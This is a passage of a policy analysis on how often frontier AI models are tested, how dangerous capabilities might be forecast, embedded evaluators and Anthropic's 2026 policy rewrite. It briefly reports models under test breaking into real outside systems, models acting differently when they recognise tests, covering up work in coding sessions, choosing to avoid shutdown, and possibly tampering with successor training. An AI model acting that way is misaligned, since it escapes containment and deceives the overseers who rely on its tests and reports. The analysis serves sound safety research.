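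Elapsed time is a cruder trigger, but it catches gains of every kind, including those from better scaffolds built by outsiders. However, when progress speeds up, a fixed interval allows larger gains between tests. Over six months, an ability that doubles every eight months grows 1.7-fold, while one that doubles every three months grows fourfold. Naver, a South Korean company, combines time with a measure of progress. According to METR, it aims to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if their performance has increased sixfold.

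Some companies use inexpensive benchmarks. Magic, which builds coding models, promised to put a full set of dangerous-capability tests in place once its models scored above 50 per cent on a public programming benchmark. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, presumes that its model is below a capability threshold if another company's model scores higher on relevant benchmarks and is definitely below that threshold. Benchmark scores reflect capability gains from any source, but only until models score near the maximum.

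Other triggers for testing follow the stages of development. Microsoft runs quick tests during pre-training, after pre-training, before deployment, and at least every six months. OpenAI's framework covers AI agents that only its staff use, if they are a substantial advance on earlier systems. Testing before internal deployment matters because staff may use a model for weeks before its release, as Anthropic's staff did with Mythos Preview after a 24-hour review.

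### The rules in force

Compute multiples have become less important. METR's December 2025 comparison of policies quotes no compute multiples from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. OpenAI's framework applies to every frontier model it plans to release, to major changes such as allowing fine-tuning, and to small updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". The last trigger is partly circular, because OpenAI has to test an update to learn whether it had such an increase. Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model for its first external release, and later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities.

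Anthropic replaced its fourfold rule when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The version that took effect in July requires a Risk Report every three to six months. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that these reports cover all of the company's public models, and internal ones that it thinks pose significant further risks. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It must also publish one within 30 days of concluding that an internal model poses much greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has already analysed. The 30 days begin when Anthropic reaches that conclusion, not when staff start using the model.

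The European Union's Code of Practice has the most detailed list of triggers. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) requires companies that sign to run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at "appropriate trigger points" throughout a model's life cycle. It suggests defining these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, computing at run time or affordances (the tools and permissions a model has). Companies must also take serious incidents into account, and test more broadly or deeply if the results call for it.

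A company must carry out a full assessment at least before it puts the model on the European market, and repeat it if there are reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. For its most capable models, it must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. However, each company chooses its own trigger points for the lighter tests, so two companies could both comply while testing at very different rates. The Commission has some means of checking. Its enforcement powers include requesting information, getting access to a model and recalling it, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

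California's SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. A large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments by the day it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Its framework must also describe how it reviews those assessments before using a model extensively inside the company. Summaries about internal use are due quarterly, or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies.

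Company policies also leave companies a lot of discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compared twelve of them with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave them scores between 8 and 34 per cent. Many of the policies qualify important actions with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and some commitments seem to have weakened without a clear explanation.

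### A quick screen before a full assessment

Frequent testing is practical only if most of the tests take little time and effort. Several policies therefore use a quick screen to decide whether a full assessment is needed. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one that had gone through a full assessment. If not, the model needed no further testing. Otherwise, Anthropic had to map the likely threats, run detailed tests, try hard to draw out the model's abilities, and forecast informally how much the results might improve before the next round. When a model was only just below a threshold, the company could also allow less than the usual fourfold increase before the next assessment.

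The two stages can each miss something. If the screen catches a dangerous gain with probability $s$, and the full assessment then recognises it with probability $f$, the chance of detection is

$$P = s \times f$$

If a screen catches 80 per cent of dangerous gains and an assessment identifies 90 per cent of those, the developer detects 72 per cent overall. Running the screen more often raises the 80 per cent only if its misses are due to chance. Three independent runs would then catch more than 99 per cent, but a screen with no hacking tasks will miss a jump in hacking ability every time.

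A broad average can have the same effect. Anthropic planned to track effective compute on a weighted mixture of data, such as coding and science. Suppose hacking made up a tenth of the mixture, and a new model improved by the equivalent of 16 times the compute in hacking but only twice the compute in everything else. Averaged in doublings, the gain would be about 2.5-fold. A fourfold trigger would not go off, even though the gain in hacking was 16-fold. Developers should therefore have a separate trigger for each dangerous ability, which takes little extra work when the tests are automated.

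### Testing every two months

With the same inputs for hacking as in the earlier margin calculation (a doubling time of 4.7 months, a seven-month jump and a doubling from better elicitation), a shorter interval has this effect:

| Time between tests | Growth between tests | Margin needed | Task length that should trigger action, if 40-hour tasks are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.4 times | 14 times | 2.9 hours |
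| 3 months | 1.6 times | 8.7 times | 4.6 hours |
| 2 months | 1.3 times | 7.5 times | 5.3 hours |
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 6.5 times | 6.1 hours |
| Continuous testing | none | 5.6 times | 7.1 hours |

Testing every two months instead of every six nearly halves the required margin, so the developer could leave its models unrestricted for four months longer. Testing more often than that adds little. Even a developer that tested its released models every day would need a margin of 5.6, because the jump alone accounts for a factor of 2.8. For example, Anthropic would have learned almost nothing from another test of Opus 4.6 in March 2026 about Mythos Preview, the much stronger model its staff were already using.

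### Tests inside a training run

A developer has to test a new model during training to divide a jump into smaller steps. Under the same assumptions, a model that comes two months after its predecessor and jumps seven months ahead of the trend makes nine months of progress at once, a 3.8-fold gain. If the gain built up evenly and tests divided it into four equal steps, ability would grow only 1.4-fold between tests. The margin would fall from 7.5 to about 2.8, provided the developer paused training to wait for each result.

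This is the best case. If half of the gain came in the last step, for instance from a new kind of reinforcement learning, the margin would have to be 3.9. If all of it came in that step, the earlier tests would not have helped. A developer that knows when large gains tend to occur can schedule its tests for those points, but past experience is least useful for a new training method, which is also a likely cause of a jump.

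Unfinished models are also harder to test. Before post-training, a model may not follow instructions or use tools well, so testers have to fine-tune a copy to see what it could do. If they do this badly, they will underestimate the model, and this larger elicitation gap will offset part of the benefit of testing early. Some companies have still committed to testing unfinished models. Amazon's policy includes evaluations during training, and Meta runs a first set of evaluations on an early checkpoint and investigates further if the model does well enough.

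A warning during training is more useful than the same warning at release because the developer can stop training, tighten security around the weights and finish its safeguards before the model becomes more capable. But stopping leaves expensive chips idle or forces the company to reassign them, so decision-makers need to agree beforehand which results would justify stopping.

### What more tests would cost

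Anthropic tried testing its models every three months, but lengthened the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". It had finished one round in 2024 three days late because its teams wanted to improve their elicitation. It also admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as step-by-step prompting or choosing the best of several answers.

Extending the interval between tests was defensible. Testing every two months instead of every six reduces the necessary margin by a factor of 1.8, but that benefit disappears if hurried testers miss 1.8 times as much ability as before. Low token limits could cause a sevenfold loss, as in AISI's hacking tests. A developer that tested every two months but missed that much would need a margin of 26, compared with 14 for careful tests twice a year. Combining frequent screens with occasional thorough assessments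 is better than running frequent mediocre ones.

#### Trials with people

Speed is hardest to achieve in biology, where the key tests are trials with people. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, point out that such studies can take months to plan, run and analyse, while models advance from week to week. They recommend comparing people working alone, the model working alone, and people working with the model. Their measure of uplift is the performance of people with the model, $H_{\text{AI}}$, divided by that of people without it, $H$:

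$$U = \frac{H_{\text{AI}}}{H}$$

Missing a danger is worse here than raising a false alarm, so they want trials large enough to have at least a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest worrying effect, which might be a fivefold uplift. If 5 per cent of people succeed alone and 25 per cent succeed with the model, each group needs about 76 people, according to a standard formula. Six such trials a year would need about 900 participants, all with suitable backgrounds and little previous experience of the task.

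Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose estimating uplift from cheap benchmark scores $B_1$ to $B_n$:

$$U \approx \beta_1 B_1 + \beta_2 B_2 + \dots + \beta_n B_n$$

Researchers would calculate the weights $\beta$ from trials with older models, then run new trials only as spot checks or when the estimated uplift passed a preset level. This two-stage design for biology would make a monthly screen possible. The screen would be least reliable after a capability jump, because each older model provides only one expensive data point and a new kind of model may help people in ways that its benchmark scores don't reflect. Spot checks should therefore be most frequent after a change in training methods, even if the estimated uplift is low.

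#### Staff and release schedules

Skilled testers are scarce, and each new model takes up their time. A month-long assessment cannot keep up with announcements nine days apart, like those of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, unless the company delays some releases or assesses similar models together.

Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that by the end of November, Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Such a pause gives testers time before the public gets a model. It does not by itself slow the growth of models' capabilities inside the company, so tests during training and before internal use remain just as urgent.

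### Tests that reached real systems

Tests of hacking ability are themselves risky because they typically give a capable model tools, a target and plenty of time, often with its usual safeguards switched off. In several incidents in 2026, including the break-in at Hugging Face in July, AI models under test got into real outside systems.

Every additional test is another opportunity for containment to fail. If each round had a 1 per cent chance of an escape, two rounds a year would carry about a 2 per cent chance, and a round every fortnight about 23 per cent. The true rate is unknown and depends heavily on the setup, but the comparison suggests that developers should improve isolation before they test more often, and should contain a new model as if it were considerably more capable than the last test result implies. Screening tests that need no network connection can run as often as the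 developer likes.

The incidents also support testing earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the incident arose much earlier in development. Until recently, outside groups often saw a model only shortly before its release. By then, a misaligned model might already have tampered with its successor's training.

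Apollo Research adds two problems that more frequent tests of the model would not solve. Much of the risk depends on a company's own procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of a model and how staff respond to a warning. And if a model behaves differently whenever it recognises a test, repeating the test could give the same false reassurance each time.

### Evaluators with standing access

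One proposed remedy is to place outside evaluators inside AI companies permanently. They could then watch abilities develop during training instead of waiting for a company to offer them a finished model. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes access comparable to an employee's, which lets evaluators follow decisions about a model, speak directly to staff and check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build the capacity for such work.

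Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a first team from METR, which will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. The METR team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A team that size can examine training results, question staff and repeat selected tests, but it cannot run a large human trial every two months.

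Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is not meaningfully independent, and could have any authority it holds revoked by Anthropic. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards that apply to financial auditors.

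The most serious objection to a strategy that relies on tests is that embedded evaluators lack authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have the power of the state behind them. EconoTimes notes that Anthropic can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings. Anthropic concedes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

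Even without authority, evaluators with standing access could see training results as they arrive and notice a jump weeks before release. They could also report that a company had skipped or rushed a test, or redefined a trigger after seeing the result. Outsiders currently have little chance of discovering this. Access would help less with abilities that nobody knows how to test. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has stressed that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

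Legislation could remove the company's power to end the arrangement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes both embedded evaluators and mandatory testing and auditing among five principles for a law on frontier AI. For testing to keep pace with training, such a law would have to require tests before internal use as well as before release, and specify who can stop a training run when a result is alarming.

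## Can research make dangerous capabilities predictable in advance?

Tests during training can find a new ability only after the model has acquired it, but a forecast could identify it before training begins. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues hoped researchers might discover scaling laws for dangerous capabilities. Developers could then predict such capabilities from a model's training data, algorithm and compute, and avoid training models that would have them.

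### What a safety plan needs from a forecast

The forecast has to be about the ability that the threshold describes. A developer who knows that its next model will score 90 per cent on a programming benchmark still doesn't know whether the model can take over a well-defended network. The forecast also has to come early enough to act on. If safeguards take three months to prepare, the developer needs at least three months' notice.

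Finally, the developer needs to know how often such forecasts are wrong near the threshold, and in which direction. Finding this out takes a long record of past forecasts. A method that has made four correct forecasts out of four could still be wrong more than half the time, because a method that is right 47 per cent of the time has a 5 per cent chance of getting its first four right. To show with the same confidence that a method is right at least 95 per cent of the time, researchers would need 59 correct forecasts in a row.

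A forecast's usefulness depends on the size of its errors. In the earlier margin calculation for hacking, a seven-month jump contributed a factor of 2.8 to a total margin of 14. A developer that could predict jumps perfectly would need a margin of only 5. If its forecasts might be too low by a factor of two, it would need a margin of 10. If they might be too low by a factor of 2.8, it would need 14, the same as without forecasts.

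*Declare and Justify* (2024), a paper on AI evaluations, lists the assumptions evaluators make when they forecast from present models. They assume that precursors to dangerous capabilities will appear early enough, and that they are tracking every relevant factor that will change between today's models and later ones. A new algorithm can make the second assumption false without anyone outside the AI company knowing.

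### Fine-tuning small models

While every existing model scores at chance on a task, researchers have no trend to extrapolate. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, got around this by fine-tuning models on the task. Weaker models then began to beat chance, and with more fine-tuning examples, even weaker models did.

They describe a model's accuracy as flat until its pre-training loss $L$ falls to some value $E$, and as rising in a straight line after that:

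$$\text{accuracy} = B + A \max(E - L,\, 0)$$

Here $B$ is the score at chance and $A$ is the slope. Fine-tuning on $D$ examples moves the turning point $E$ to a higher loss, which a weaker model can reach. The shift follows a regular curve, which they call an emergence law:

$$E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

To make a forecast, the researchers fine-tune many small models on different numbers of examples and fit $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ to the results. They then extrapolate the curve to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. This gives the loss at which a model should start to succeed without fine-tuning, and they use standard scaling laws to estimate the compute needed to reach that loss.

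Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. They fitted the curve to versions with 3 billion weights, which had not yet meaningfully beaten chance, and checked it against versions with 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the predicted turning point was within 0.1 of the true one on the scale of the loss. They then left out the later training checkpoints to see how early they could have made a successful prediction:

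| Benchmark | How far ahead, in training compute | Equivalent time at fifteenfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Broad multiple-choice exam (MMLU) | 4.3 times | 6.5 months |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 3.9 times | 6 months |
| Judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) | 2.3 times | 3.7 months |
| Common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) | 1.9 times | 2.8 months |

Six months' warning of a dangerous capability would be useful, but three months would often be too short. OpenAI has predicted models' abilities from smaller models trained with a thousandth of the compute, but only on tasks where the smaller models already did better than chance.

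The method predicts when a model will start to improve at a task, and a dangerous level may come much later. The tolerance of 0.1 in loss also allows large errors in the predicted size of large models. Snell and colleagues tried the method on a hard programming benchmark where Meta's Llama 2 models scored below 0.2 per cent, and predicted that improvement would begin at about 325 billion weights, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this prediction. By their estimate, the loss at that size is only 0.15 lower than in the largest Llama 2 model, which has 70 billion weights, so an error of 0.1 would probably make the predicted size wrong by a factor of two or more.

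Dangerous abilities are harder to forecast this way than school mathematics, because the method needs hundreds of worked examples. Few people could write hundreds of complete network attacks, and a collection of worked steps towards a biological weapon would itself be dangerous. Snell and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning may work less well on agent tasks that combine many skills, as most serious hacking does.

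Companies have a commercial reason to improve the method. Snell and colleagues correctly predicted that a second OpenLLaMA series, trained on different data, would start to succeed on the multiple-choice exam earlier than the first. A developer could use such predictions to choose better training data cheaply, and the better data would also bring new abilities sooner.

### Rare behaviour among billions of queries

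A developer may test a finished model with a thousand queries and then release it to people who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) ask how the model will behave at that scale if nothing went wrong in the test.

A single answer is either harmful or not, so a thousand safe answers look identical. But a model's answers vary from one try to the next, and every query has some probability of producing a harmful one, even if it is one in a million. Jones and colleagues measure these probabilities and look at the highest. With more queries, the most dangerous one gets more dangerous, and it does so in a regular way. If $p_n$ is the probability for the worst of $n$ queries, then for large $n$

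$$-\ln(-\ln p_n) \approx a + b \ln n$$

The result comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of rare maximums. The researchers fit the straight line to the ten most dangerous test queries and extend it. In an invented example, suppose the worst of 10 queries works once in a million tries and the worst of 100 works once in 10,000. The line then continues like this:

| Number of queries | Chance that the worst one produces harm on a single try |
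|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 60 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 15 |

A tester who tried 100 such queries once each would almost certainly see nothing wrong. A refusal rate such as Astra's 91.5 per cent is also incomplete evidence about safeguards, because it is an average and an attacker wants the query that works best.

For the main experiments, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and put them to several Claude models. When they used 900 queries to forecast the probability that the worst of 90,000 would produce a harmful answer, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Across all their settings the average error was about fiftyfold, so some misses must have been very large. The forecasts were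 too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that extrapolated from typical queries. They mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation. In a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing the key information, the average error was only about 1.5-fold.

They tried the same approach on misaligned choices, such as avoiding shutdown. They gave a model thousands of different standing instructions and then asked it multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points, but 14 points when no instruction in the test sample had made the harmful choice the more likely one. They caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended work. That matters for cases like Mythos Preview's rare cover-ups, which occurred during real coding sessions.

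Of the methods here, this one has the best-measured error rate on a dangerous behaviour. The developer must already have the model to use it, so it can't forecast a future model's abilities, but a new training method doesn't invalidate it either. The forecasts assume that test queries resemble real ones, and attackers change their queries when they learn what works. The largest extrapolation Jones and colleagues checked was about a thousandfold, while forecasting from a thousand test queries to a billion real ones requires a millionfold one.

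### From release dates to benchmark scores

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, offer much longer notice. They forecast how well the best AI agents will do on a benchmark from nothing more than a date. They first fit a straight line to the general ability of leading models over time, using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. They then fit an S-shaped curve that relates the rating to the benchmark score:

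$$\text{rating} = c\,t + d, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(g \times \text{rating} + h)}}$$

Here $t$ is the release date, and $c$, $d$, $g$ and $h$ come from past models. The extra step helps because leading models nearly always have a rating, even if few people have run them on a given benchmark.

They tested the approach by fitting it to older models and predicting newer models' scores, using 38 models and six benchmarks. The typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted scores directly from dates. A version that replaced the rating with a summary of other benchmark scores had a slightly smaller error, 8.2 points, but the data for it were often missing for the newest models. Some of these tests looked only two months ahead, so they provide little evidence about errors over a year or more.

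In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues published forecasts for three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026, simple scaffold | Forecast for January 2026, best scaffolds | Forecast date of a high score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench (hacking) | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
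| RE-Bench (AI research) | 0.73 | no forecast | 1.0, the expert level, in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

Mythos Preview got a perfect score on Cybench in April 2026, eight months before the hacking forecast's central date and at the very beginning of its interval. An earlier model may have passed 90 per cent sooner. The comparison is approximate because Anthropic did not use the whole benchmark. One early result doesn't prove that the interval was wrong, but Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative, because nearly all their data came from models built before companies began training models to reason at length.

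A developer that planned for the forecast's central date would have been eight months late. One that planned for the start of the interval would have had 14 months to prepare and been roughly on time, although the forecast put the chance of such an early date at only about 1 in 40. For AI research, the interval spans nearly eight years, and a developer preparing for its earliest date would have had to finish within six months of publication.

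The other weakness is that the forecast is of when models will saturate a test. This shows a developer when it will need a harder test, but not when models will be able to defeat hardened targets.

### Signals inside the network

A developer might also get an early warning by looking inside a model during training. The best-known example is the induction head, a small mechanism that lets a model continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains "A B C A B", the mechanism finds what followed the first "A B" and predicts "C".

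*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a study of 34 models in which every model with more than one layer acquired this ability abruptly, after training on roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The models' benefit from earlier text more than doubled. Yet the overall loss showed only a small bump, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of AI models. The change was obvious only on a purpose-built measure that compares how well a model predicts the 500th and 50th tokens of a text.

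The mechanism behind a capability sometimes forms before the behaviour changes. When researchers train a small network on modular arithmetic (the kind used for clock times), it soon gets every training example right but keeps failing on new ones. Much later, it suddenly succeeds on those too. Researchers worked out the algorithm a finished network uses, then looked for traces of it in copies saved earlier in training. They found that the mechanism had grown steadily while test scores stayed flat. Barez and colleagues report similar findings in language models, where structures for grammar and for recalling facts formed before the corresponding scores rose.

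These researchers needed the finished network to know what to look for. Barez and colleagues conclude that nearly all the evidence for early warnings of this kind is retrospective, and that forecasting safety-relevant changes in ability remains underdeveloped. A developer whose model is the first to have some dangerous ability has no finished example to study. The approach may be more useful to later developers. Once one model can defeat hardened systems, researchers could try to identify the mechanism behind that ability and watch for it in other models, provided that those models learn the ability in the same way.

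Even a good internal measure may not be enough to predict when the jump will come. In one controlled experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, many components each developed gradually, but their combined effect appeared as a sharp transition. Someone watching the components would have seen them developing without knowing how much development the transition required.

The advantage of internal monitoring over methods that extrapolate from older models is that it tracks the actual training run. If a new training method produces a mechanism that researchers already recognise, they could notice it, but they probably couldn't if the mechanism is also new.

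### Expert judgement

Experts can consider information that no formula includes. For example, a company's staff know which new training methods they plan to use and may already have seen them work on a small scale.

In their public forecasts, experts mostly underestimated AI progress in 2026. AISI expected Zero Energy to last much longer than it did, and Cotra's central forecast of time horizons was too low. But she had given a 20 per cent chance to a result about as high as the one in November, so her forecast would have given ten months' notice to a developer that prepares for outcomes with that probability. Experts are therefore more useful to a safety plan when they give probabilities for the levels that would trigger action, rather than only a central estimate.

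Two forecasts are too few to establish an error rate, and people tend to remember the failures. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies behind the frontier, would create a better record. Every three to six months, a company using it would give an outside auditor its estimates of when its models will pass each early-warning threshold. After a few years, the auditor could work out how often models had passed a threshold earlier than the company estimated.

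### Predicting harmful uplift from benchmarks

In biology, the quantity that matters most is uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues propose estimating it from cheap benchmark scores, which would address it more directly than any other method here. They suggest different benchmarks for each danger, such as biology exams and instruction-following tests for biological uplift, and coding and exploit-writing tests for hacking.

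There is very little data to fit a formula that predicts harmful uplift from benchmark scores. Of nine public evaluations of harmful uplift, four gave no ratio comparing people's performance with and without a model, and only one published its data. The longest series for one task covers three Claude models. Compared with people who had no model, people planning how to reconstruct a virus did 1.32 times as well with Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 times as well with Opus 4, and 1.97 times as well with Opus 4.5. A formula with three adjustable weights can fit three results perfectly even if it uses irrelevant benchmarks.

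The results are also noisy. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it reported an uplift of 2.1 on drafting plans to acquire biological weapons. In a later trial of the same kind, the model's uplift was 1.5, which was not statistically significantly different from no uplift. The difference between those two results is three times the difference between Sonnet 3.7 and its successor, Sonnet 4, in the later trial. No published ratio exceeds 2.5, so a forecast of fivefold uplift would lie far outside the data.

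Testing models on harmless substitute tasks adds another source of error. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest accepting a substitute if it explains at least a quarter of the variation in performance on similar tasks. That is a reasonable standard for early research, but it leaves up to three quarters of the variation unexplained, which is too much for a decision near a threshold.

### Could any method foresee a new training method?

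Barnett and Thiergart point out that better algorithms can produce a dangerous ability with no increase in compute, so a forecast based on compute alone would show no change. Pimpale and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using dates, which reflect the usual rate of improvement in algorithms, but their forecasts would still miss an unusually large improvement. The emergence law depends on a stable relationship between a model's loss and its abilities, which Snell and colleagues admit may not hold for models with a different design or training method. Reinforcement learning, for example, can greatly improve a model's results on long tasks without making it any better at predicting ordinary text.

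However, a developer knows about its own new method before anyone else. It could apply the method to small models of several sizes, measure the gain on each dangerous ability, and extrapolate to the large model before training it. This would catch a method whose benefit grows steadily with model size but miss one that helps only above a certain size, as step-by-step prompting once did. Fine-tuning the small models might reveal some of those cases, but that would need to be tested.

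METR's template shows how such a forecast could affect decisions. Before a company scales up its leading model, it must use test results and scaling laws to argue that the next round of training will not pass a dangerous threshold without adequate safeguards. An outside organisation has to approve the argument, and the company must not train beyond the point it covers. The template also requires a full evaluation after every fourfold increase in effective compute. Snell and colleagues could forecast about that far ahead on two of their four benchmarks, but only about a twofold increase ahead on the others. With today's methods, a company could therefore justify twofold steps more honestly than fourfold ones, but it would have to stop to test about twice as often.

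The most valuable research would forecast dangerous abilities before training and publish how the forecasts turned out. Before each large run, a developer could file its predicted range for each dangerous-ability test, and the method it used, with an outside evaluator. If five companies each did this for three abilities and four models a year, they would produce 60 forecasts. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government safety institutes run shared forecasting models and combine results from different developers, which would allow forecasts to be pooled without companies seeing their rivals' data.

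With sixty forecasts a year, researchers could quickly learn whether a method works on ordinary models. Learning how well it predicts jumps would take longer, because jumps are rare and forecasts about the same surprising model tend to be wrong together.

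## What else can a safety strategy rest on if warning may fail?

Tests and forecasts can miss a capability jump, so a developer also needs a plan for models that it has misjudged. It can base its decisions on more than thresholds, release a model in stages, watch how people use it, or make each new model a smaller step up from the last. All of these approaches rely less on a single test before release, but they still need measurements.

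### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's earlier policy matched each capability threshold with a set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. The company described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that the company would pause if the safeguards were not ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, contains no such commitment.

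Competition was the main reason. The risk to the public depends on every developer, and if one paused while the rest carried on, those with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI advanced. Anthropic had also hoped that its thresholds would help create agreement about AI risks, but it found them "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In biology, its models had begun to pass most of the tests that were quick and easy to run. The company could no longer use those tests as evidence of safety, but it still had no proof of danger, so it had a weak case for asking rivals to act.

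Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for AI research, but admitted that this too was getting harder to establish and took more subjective judgement than it liked. It had a similar problem with the sixfold buffer in its first policy. By late 2024, the company conceded that its methods could not predict a buffer with confidence, and that in one domain it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

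The new policy separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that can automate research, the policy recommends that the industry have security strong enough to stop even state-backed thieves. Anthropic promises only to research such security, to log all critical development work and have AI check the logs, and to report on its progress. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of non-binding safety goals, and Risk Reports that explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks. An outside reviewer must examine a Risk Report if it covers a model above the threshold for automating research and the public version leaves out important information.

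Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead with a model above the research threshold but cannot yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for GovAI, at first viewed the rewrite rather negatively. They thought a pause would have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and that a report that describes the risk as unacceptable but justifies deployment would not get the same reaction. They changed their minds partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. A footnote in the old policy already let it weaken its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones. They also point out that the old rules gave the company a reason not to declare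 that a model had reached a threshold, since that would trigger expensive measures. They think it is better for the company to drop a promise openly than to keep one it would not honour.

Williams and Freund still have several objections. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and usually decides what to redact. Other companies may copy the weaker commitments without the extra reporting. Some people have lost trust in Anthropic because it let them believe that its promise to pause was binding. Williams and Freund also argue that if the problem is competition, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Anthropic has since added, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, but that wording does not oblige it to pause.

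A written argument about risk works better than a threshold when results are ambiguous, and it can cover an ability for which the policy has no threshold, such as hacking, but it does not help much with a jump. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale. The new commitments also require difficult measurements. Anthropic must forecast its rivals' progress as well as its own to know that it has a clear lead, and it must know the normal pace of research to tell whether AI has doubled it. The policy explains that if effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, doubling the pace means roughly 81-fold growth, because a year then contains two years' progress. If the normal figure were fifteenfold, doubling the pace would mean 225-fold growth.

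### Releasing to defenders first

Anthropic and OpenAI both gave defenders access to their strongest hacking models before the general public. This works if defenders can fix their systems before attackers get an equivalent model elsewhere. The hardest source to control is an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months, based on which earlier closed model each one matched. AISI gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the 32-step range, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The matches on the short tasks stayed the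 same when AISI allowed 20 times as many tokens, but it did not try especially hard to draw out the open models' abilities, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

Mythos Preview was announced in April 2026. If open models lag by four to seven months, an equivalent one would appear between August and November. That assumes other developers can reproduce the jump, which AISI says its results cannot predict. The old trend would have reached Mythos Preview's level in about November, so if open models instead stayed four to seven months behind that trend, defenders would have until some time between March and June 2027. A jump by one company can therefore lengthen the head start. But GPT-5.5 did about as well on AISI's tests, also in April, so it would be unwise to plan on the longer period.

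Attacks also get cheaper when open models catch up. A full run on the cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past this by asking again.

Staged release is useful when the developer has already noticed a jump. It can also reveal abilities that testers missed, because the first users are skilled and few enough to monitor. But a company that suspects nothing has no reason to hold a model back unless its policy is to restrict every new model at first. Staged release also doesn't protect against theft or misuse inside the company. It is less useful in biology, where defenders may need a new vaccine, than in software, where they may be able to release a fix within days.

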